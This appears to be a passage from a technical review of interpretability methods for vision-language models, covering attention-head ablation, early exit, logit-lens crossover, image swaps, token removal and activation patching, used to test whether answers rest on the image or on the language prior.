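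Vankadaru and DuTell looked for the components that write this evidence into the answer. They selected the 20 attention heads whose output at the answer position most favours the image's answer, which they call arbitration heads. They chose the heads using half of the conflicts and replaced the heads' outputs with averages on the other half. In seven of the eight architectures, this reversed 4 to 25% of image wins, more than replacing the outputs of random heads from the same layers did. In Gemma-3, the method found no effective heads, but a different way of ranking heads found some. The size of the effect is uncertain even within one model. In LLaVA-1.5, it was 10.5%, but only 1.3% with another selection of heads and a different rule for counting reversals.

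Strengthening the heads was less successful than removing them. When the researchers tripled each head's deviation from its average output, 12 to 33% of the prior's wins on WHOOPS became image wins. On ViLP, another set of conflicts, strengthening the chosen heads worked better than strengthening random ones in only five of nine models, and it eliminated 3 to 12% of the existing image wins. The heads carry some of the evidence, but strengthening them doesn't reliably ground answers in the image.

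### Do the last layers favour the prior?

If the last layers push answers towards the prior, stopping early should help when the image contradicts it. The researchers tested this on NaturalBench, which pairs each yes/no question with two photographs that have opposite answers. When the photograph contradicted the model's text-only answer, stopping after 20 of the 32 layers gave the answer that matched the photograph more often than running the full model did. The gain was 6.8 points in LLaVA-NeXT, 1.6 in LLaVA-1.5 and 7.0 in BakLLaVA.

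This resembles the overthinking that Halawi and colleagues found with misleading demonstrations, but the exit's answer and the full model's answer are computed differently. For the exit, Vankadaru and DuTell first subtracted the median margin over all items, which removes a general preference for "yes" or "no" that remains in the full model's answer. On these photographs the text-only answer is mostly a default "yes" or "no", so removing the preference will by itself change some conflict items to the answer the image supports.

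The gains fit this explanation. LLaVA-NeXT answers "yes" to 33% of the questions and BakLLaVA to 66%, and both gain about seven points. LLaVA-1.5 answers "yes" to 52% and gains very little. Overall accuracy at the exit only matched that of the full model, so the exit must have lost correct answers on questions where the image and the default agreed. Subtracting the median from the final margin as well would show how much of the gain comes from stopping early.

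### Predictions that failed

Vankadaru and DuTell fixed the criteria for 19 tests before running them. Two tests succeeded on every model, seven failed, seven gave mixed results, and three could not be completed. One of the two successes is partly retrospective, because the researchers added its criterion after seeing the results for three models.

Contrary to expectation, sharpening the object or raising its contrast did not help the image win over the prior in any of nine models. The win rate changed by between −4.5 and +0.8 points, apparently because further enhancement doesn't help when the object is already clear. The object's greater importance also did not carry over to NaturalBench photographs, where editing the rest of the picture mattered at least as much on average.

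Another idea that failed is that the image's evidence and the prior compete as two separate signals at the answer position. To find directions that carry only the prior, the researchers took the 256 most variable directions from runs without an image. Replacing the state's components along those directions with averages reversed 21 to 33% of the cases where the prior had won in the three LLaVA models. But using directions from runs with images reversed almost as many, 19 to 25%. The image's evidence and the prior seem to share most of their directions by then, so one can't simply be erased to leave the other.

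None of the four other predictions in their plan held. One was that the crossing would fall between 55 and 70% of the depth in every model, but it fell outside that range in five of the fifteen.

### Is the lens crossover a decision?

Three models appear in both the lens study and the patching study:

| Model | Lens crossover, colour | Lens crossover, size | Crossing in the patching study |
|---|---|---|---|
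| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 40% | 47% | 57% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42% | 53% | 58% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 52% | 45% | 53% |

In the two 7B models, the lens ranks the image's colour first well before most of the evidence has reached the answer position. This explains why Nooralahzadeh and colleagues changed only 0 to 1% of answers from the image's colour to the usual one when they patched the last position. Their LLaVA-1.5 examples use layer 12, where the answer position carries about 2% of the effect in the finer map. Patching the last position reproduces 72% of the effect at layer 24 of LLaVA-1.5, and it works from layer 27 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, so their conclusion that it doesn't work for vision-language models is too general.

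The two depths also measure different things. A crossover requires only a positive margin, however small, so a constant bias in the lens toward "blue" over "yellow" could produce one even if the image had no effect. The crossing in the patching study comes from comparing two versions of the same picture, so a constant bias cancels out.

A stricter lens criterion removes most of the disagreement. On WHOOPS conflicts, Vankadaru and DuTell recorded when the lens margin first reached half of its final value. In LLaVA-1.5-7B this happened after 20 of the 32 layers, or 63% of the depth, the same depth as the crossing in the finer map. The criterion may not explain the whole difference, because one study uses recoloured objects and the other a wide range of odd scenes.

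The patching depth doesn't mark the moment of decision either. In the LLaVA models, the researchers replaced the states of all image tokens with an average just past the middle of the network and at two later layers. This reversed 40 to 55% of the cases where the image's answer had won. In the rest, enough evidence had already left the image tokens for that answer to win. Some items are decided earlier than the average crossing suggests, while others still depend on the image tokens at that depth.

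Steering experiments support this. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues added the average difference between recoloured and normal pictures to the hidden states of InternVL2-8B. This raised accuracy by 3.4 points at layer 3 but by at most 0.3 points at layer 26. They call layer 26 the model's crossover layer, although their average for colour is layer 21. They conclude that the decision can be observed at the crossover, but that an intervention has to come earlier.

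Even the word "observed" overstates the evidence for LLaVA-1.5-7B, because its lens margin predicts the winner with an AUROC of only 0.59 at a quarter of the depth and 0.71 at half. A crossover at 42% means that the lens has begun to rank "blue" above "yellow". To show that the model has decided by then, one would need to patch the answer position at that layer and find that the final answer changes.

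## Testing what an early-settled answer rests on

Patching is only one way to find out what an answer depends on, and cheaper tests should come first. Suppose a model sees an ordinary yellow banana and "yellow" settles at layer 10 of 32. The image and the prior agree here, as they do for many real questions, so the trajectory can't show which of them produced the word. These tests, in this order, narrow it down:

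1. Ask the question without the image and record the answer as the prior. If the answer changes, the image made a difference. If it stays the same, the text is enough to produce it, though the model may still have used the image.
2. Swap in a matched image for which a different answer is correct. If the model gives the new correct answer, its final answer depends on the image. If not, it either ignored the image or missed the difference.
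3. Edit only the relevant object, and edit an equal area elsewhere as a control. If only the first edit moves the answer, the answer depends on the right part of the image.
4. Remove the image tokens from layer $k$ onward, for every $k$. This gives the depth after which the answer no longer needs them.
5. Copy states from the swapped image's run into the original run, at the image tokens and at the answer position. This shows where the deciding information is at each depth.
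6. Compare early and late answers that share the same format, word frequency and other covariates. If the early ones still follow swaps less often, depth carries some information about grounding.

The first five tests classify individual answers. Only the last one tests whether settling depth has anything to do with the result.

### Questions that need no image

Text alone is enough for more questions than benchmark designers intend. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, gave several models the questions and answer options from three video benchmarks, without the videos. These are some of the accuracies:

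| | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 41.0% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3% | 52.7% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that 40 to 60% of the questions can be answered from text alone, but this includes lucky guesses. If a model can answer a share $s$ of the questions from text and guesses the rest with success rate $g$, its accuracy is $s + (1-s)g$. With $g = 0.25$, $s$ on VideoMME is $(0.582 - 0.25)/0.75$, or about 44%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 31% for GPT-5. These shares are still large for a benchmark whose designers tried to filter out such questions.

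The wording of some questions reveals the answer. For example, one asks how a cookie changes after being decorated, and the correct option is that it becomes more colorful. For other questions, the model can use general knowledge, rule out implausible options, or infer what such a video would probably show.

The prior has to come from the model under study, because stronger models can answer more questions without the video. Text-only accuracy on VideoMMMU rose from 52.7% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 61.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Similarly, in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, 46% of image questions were answered without the image by at least one of five models, and leaving out one model lowers that share to as little as 38%.

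Image benchmarks also differ widely in how often models can answer without the image. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracies of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on the expert-level questions of MMMU. It samples eight responses per question, which helps distinguish knowledge from lucky guesses, since a model guessing among four options would get only about two right. The models in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) answered 40 to 69% of its basic questions correctly with the image, but only 5 to 9% without it.

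"Without the image" can also mean different things. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) uses a black image, because some models don't accept a prompt with no image at all. But a black image is unlike most training images, and that difference may affect the model's answer. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026), replacing missing images with all-black or all-white ones mostly gave negligible gains over text alone and sometimes made accuracy and calibration worse. It is safest to try no image, a blank image and an unrelated photograph. If the answers disagree, the prior for that question is uncertain.

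Random variation can look like an effect of the image. De Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, tested models that steer simulated vehicles. One model chose a different action for 77% of the frames when they replaced the image with a blank one, but it also did so 79% of the time when they sent the same image twice. Another model's usable answers showed no effect, and it seemed to react to blank images only because its output was unusable for 54 of 144 blank frames, compared with 1 of 144 real ones.

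The blank-image test can also miss real use of the image. A simple program that chose its actions from the pixels changed only 8% of them when the image was blank, because most of the frames were symmetric. If the answer doesn't change, the image swap is still needed to check whether it depends on the image.

### The visual integration point

The run without the image also produces hidden states, so an experimenter can compare the two runs at every layer. Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, measure the cosine distance between the states at the last token position:

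$$d_\ell = 1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{image}},\, h_\ell^{\text{text}}\big)$$

They divide the questions into those where removing the image changes the answer and those where it doesn't, and average $d_\ell$ within each group. The visual integration point is the layer from which the first group's average stays clearly above the second's. They tested ten models on four general benchmarks (MME, MMBench, MMStar and MMMU) and two that target language priors (VLind-Bench and ViLP), and report an integration point for all 60 pairs of model and benchmark. The point varied little between datasets for a given model. It was around layers 18 to 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and layers 20 to 22 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B.

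The way Long and colleagues formed the groups makes the two averages likely to separate at some layer, because the final states must differ when the answer changes but can be nearly the same when it doesn't. The location of this point is more informative than its existence, but they chose the threshold and the layer by eye. Their automatic rule gives layer 16 instead of 20 for Gemma-3-4B. For LLaVA-1.5-7B they use layer 9, but elsewhere place the point around layer 12.

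The point also comes before the evidence moves to the answer position in Vankadaru and DuTell's patching study. It comes at 28% of the depth in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 30% in Llama-3.2-11B and 64% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while the patching curves cross at 58%, 53% and 73%. The image evidently changes the state well before that state determines the answer.

The states can differ even when the image is irrelevant to the question. As a control, Long and colleagues paired text-only commonsense questions with random photographs. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the distance between the states before the integration point was larger for these questions than for ordinary visual ones.

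To measure how much a model uses the image on a single question, they average the distance from the integration point to the last layer and call the result total visual integration. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they compared its rank correlation with correctness to those of some alternatives:

| Measure | VLind-Bench | ViLP |
|---|---|---|
| Total visual integration | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| The same idea with logit-lens outputs (two distances) | −0.17, −0.23 | 0.29, 0.29 |
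| Divergence between the final outputs | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Attention to the image | 0.09 | −0.04 |

These correlations are high, but the questions make them hard to interpret. Long and colleagues turned each VLind-Bench item into a question whose correct answer is "yes", such as whether the Statue of Liberty is holding a sword. A model that says "no" without the image can be right only by changing its answer, and the states for "yes" and "no" differ in any case. Total visual integration may therefore mostly detect that the answer changed, which comparing the two answers would also show. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the divergence between the final outputs should then have correlated about as strongly.

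Another experiment increased Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention to the image. Total visual integration nearly quadrupled, from 0.038 to 0.144, but accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 52.3%. The measure is useful for choosing which layers to patch, but it doesn't replace a test with a different image.

### Swapping the image

A good image swap changes the correct answer and little else. NaturalBench has suitable image pairs for yes/no questions, and ViLP has one image per question that fits the language prior and two that contradict it. An answer counts as following the swap only if the model answers correctly for both images. If the answer changes to a wrong one, the model is responding to the image, but not necessarily to the relevant evidence in it.

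Each pair also needs a control image that differs from the original but has the same correct answer, so the model's answer should stay the same. On yes/no questions, a model that answers at random gets both images of a pair right a quarter of the time.

Mirroring an image creates a swapped version without a new photograph. De Curtò and colleagues flipped top-down views of a road so that "left" and "right" should trade places while the distance to the car ahead stays the same. Gemma 4 12B judged whether that car was close with a balanced accuracy of 86%, but it swapped left and right correctly in none of 43 cases. The best of the six models did so in 13% of cases. A model can use an image for one question and not for another, so a swap test on colours is weak evidence about answers to spatial questions.

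A successful swap shows that the final answer depends on the image, but the early reading may not. Suppose that at layer 10 "yellow" leads "blue" by 2.0 logits for a yellow banana and by 1.9 for a blue one. At the last layer, "yellow" leads by 5 for the yellow banana and trails by 3 for the blue one. The swap changes the final answer but barely changes the reading at layer 10, so "yellow" settled early because of the prior or the lens, and the evidence from the image arrived later. If "yellow" had trailed by 1.5 at layer 10 for the blue banana, the image would already have affected the reading there. Experimenters should therefore compare the margins at the settling layer as well as the final answers.

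### Editing only the relevant object

Swapping the photograph can also change the background, so the next test edits only the object. In the conflict experiments, editing the contradicting object could shift the margin when an edit of the same size elsewhere barely changed it.

The editing itself can leave traces that the model reacts to. When Vankadaru and DuTell resized objects, they also pasted each object back at its original size, which left the margin unchanged. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recolour one object, ask about it, and then ask about an unchanged object as a control. If both answers move towards the new colour, the edit may have made the colour word more likely in general.

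Edits can also disappear before they reach the model. Vankadaru and DuTell found almost no effect of blur and noise on three models when they edited the full-size image, because the processor then shrank it to 336 or 224 pixels. The estimated effect of image clarity was 0.06, 0.07 and −0.01, compared with 0.31, 0.31 and 0.33 when they edited the image after resizing. Shrinking an image from 1,344 to 336 pixels on each side averages every 16 pixels into one, which reduces independent noise by a factor of four. Experimenters should save the processed image and check that the edit is still visible in it.

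Even a visible edit may leave the answer unchanged for reasons unrelated to the question's wording. If the experimenter blurs a sink, the model can still infer from the rest of the bathroom that a sink is there. Editing everything except the sink helps detect this. If the answer then changes, the model was relying on the scene, a shortcut that comes from the image.

### Removing the image tokens at each depth

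The first three tests change the input. Removal keeps the input unchanged and tests up to which layer the model needs the image tokens. In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) run the model normally up to a chosen layer and then keep only the states at the text positions. They apply the same selection to the position numbers, the attention mask and the cache, so that the remaining tokens keep their original positions. Setting the image states to zero is not equivalent to removing them, because the zeroed tokens can still receive attention and later layers can write to them.

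For a single answer, the result is the depth

$$k^* = \min\{k : \text{removal after layer } j \text{ leaves the answer unchanged for all } j \ge k\}$$

If $k^*$ is 0, the model can reach its answer without the image tokens. If $k^*$ is lower than the settling depth, the text positions already hold enough information from the image when the answer settles. If it is higher, the lens shows the final answer at a depth where removing the image tokens can still change it.

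The clearest recent results are benchmark averages. Jiang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *V-CoLA*, removed all image tokens after different layers of Qwen3.5-9B, which has 32 layers:

| Image tokens removed after | MME | MMBench | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 967.3 | 22.6 | 83.7 |
| Layer 12 | 2,169.5 | 80.4 | 90.6 |
| Layer 24 | 2,401.6 | 85.2 | 92.3 |
| Never | 2,398.2 | 85.6 | 92.2 |

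Removal after layer 24 barely changed any of the three scores. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that deep layers reason independently of vision. But those layers can still use image information already held at the text positions, as in the earlier removal experiments.

The ScienceQA column shows how a flat curve can mislead. The model still scores 83.7 when the image tokens are removed after the first layer, probably because many of the questions hardly need the image. On MMBench, the same removal lowers the score to about what guessing among four options would give. A removal curve is therefore informative only for questions that the model fails without the image.

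The depth also depends on the task. *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the information horizon as the layer after which all image tokens become redundant. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this was around layer 20 of 28 for general questions and around layer 27 for reading text in images. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing the image tokens at layer 16 of 32 already had little effect on the MME benchmark.

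Ghosh and colleagues found that removing the image early harms single-token answers much less than captions. A caption requires many predictions, and the model may need to use the image again for each one. The $k^*$ for an answer's first token therefore doesn't apply to the rest of the answer.

Some newer models complicate this test because the image enters more than once. Qwen3-VL adds image features to the outputs of the first three layers of its language model, and the original DeepStack model does so in the first four. An experimenter who removes or replaces the image at the input also has to remove or replace the features added at these layers.

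Du and colleagues measured the effect by giving the image entry points different versions of a photograph. In DeepStack, 63% of the answers changed to the new colour when only the later entry points received a recoloured object, compared with 5% when only the input did. The pattern was reversed in the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, where 65 to 74% of the answers changed when only the input was altered and none changed when only the later entry points were.

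A model does not always need the entry it follows when two entries conflict. Setting an entry to zero tests whether the model can do without it, and on questions about objects' attributes, DeepStack scored at least 76.1% with either entry set to zero, compared with 79.5% with both. Swapping features instead tests which entry the model follows when both are present.

### Patching the image, the question and the answer position

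Patching replaces a token's state but leaves the token in place. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) scores a patch by how much it raises the probability of the replacement image's answer. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the same effect as replacing the whole image. If patching the answer position at the layer where the answer settles gives a score near 1, the state there already determines the answer. If it gives 0 while patching the image tokens gives 1, the answer still depends on what later layers retrieve from the image.

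If neither patch works, the information may be at the question tokens. Salazar and colleagues replaced the states of all text tokens in every layer of Qwen3-VL-4B, so that the text and image tokens carried opposing information. For spatial relations in natural images, the answer followed the text tokens in 91% of cases. For naming an object, it followed the image tokens in 97%. For an object's location, it followed the image tokens in every synthetic image, but the text tokens in 90% of natural ones.

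When the prompt listed the possible answers, more of the information about an object's identity passed through the text tokens. The patching experiment should therefore use the same prompt as the measurement of settling depth.

Blocking a route gives weaker evidence than patching it. When Salazar and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the image, the model could often get the same information through the question tokens, and it kept its accuracy. So if the answer doesn't change when a route is blocked, that doesn't show that the model normally ignores the route. Removing image tokens can mislead in the same way.

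Patching can combine states that never occur together. If a patch replaces the states at the image tokens, the question tokens still contain information from the original image, and the later layers may respond to the mismatch. One control copies a state back into its own run, which must reproduce the output if the code is correct. Another copies states from a different image with the same correct answer, which should leave the answer unchanged unless the mismatch alone has an effect.

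### Do early answers follow the image less often?

The experimenter can then compare how early and late answers respond to an image swap. In an invented study of 200 answers, half settle early. After the swap, 35 of the 100 early answers follow the new image, compared with 65 of the 100 late ones. This looks like strong evidence that early answers rest on shortcuts.

The picture changes when the answers are divided by question type:

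| Question type | Early answers that follow the swap | Late answers that follow the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 20 of 80 (25%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Open | 15 of 20 (75%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| All | 35 of 100 (35%) | 65 of 100 (65%) |

Within each question type, early and late answers follow the swap equally often. The overall 30-point difference arises entirely because yes/no questions make up 80% of the early answers and only 20% of the late ones.

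Real benchmarks have similar differences between question types. In Long and colleagues' data for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the image changed 23% and 34% of the answers on the two yes/no benchmarks, and 55 to 70% on the four multiple-choice ones. If yes/no answers also settle earlier, a mixed dataset will show a link between how early an answer settles and how much it depends on the image, even if there is no such link within either format.

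Equal rates in a small sample don't prove that depth is irrelevant. In the invented study, the 95% margin of error for the difference within each question type is about 21 points, because one of the two groups has only 20 answers. Averaging the two types reduces it to about 15 points, and getting it down to 5 would take nine times as many answers, or 1,800.

Question type and word frequency are suitable strata because neither depends on whether the model used the image. Correctness does depend on it, so restricting the comparison to correct answers can hide a real link between depth and grounding or create a false one. The restricted comparison is still worth reporting alongside the results for all answers.
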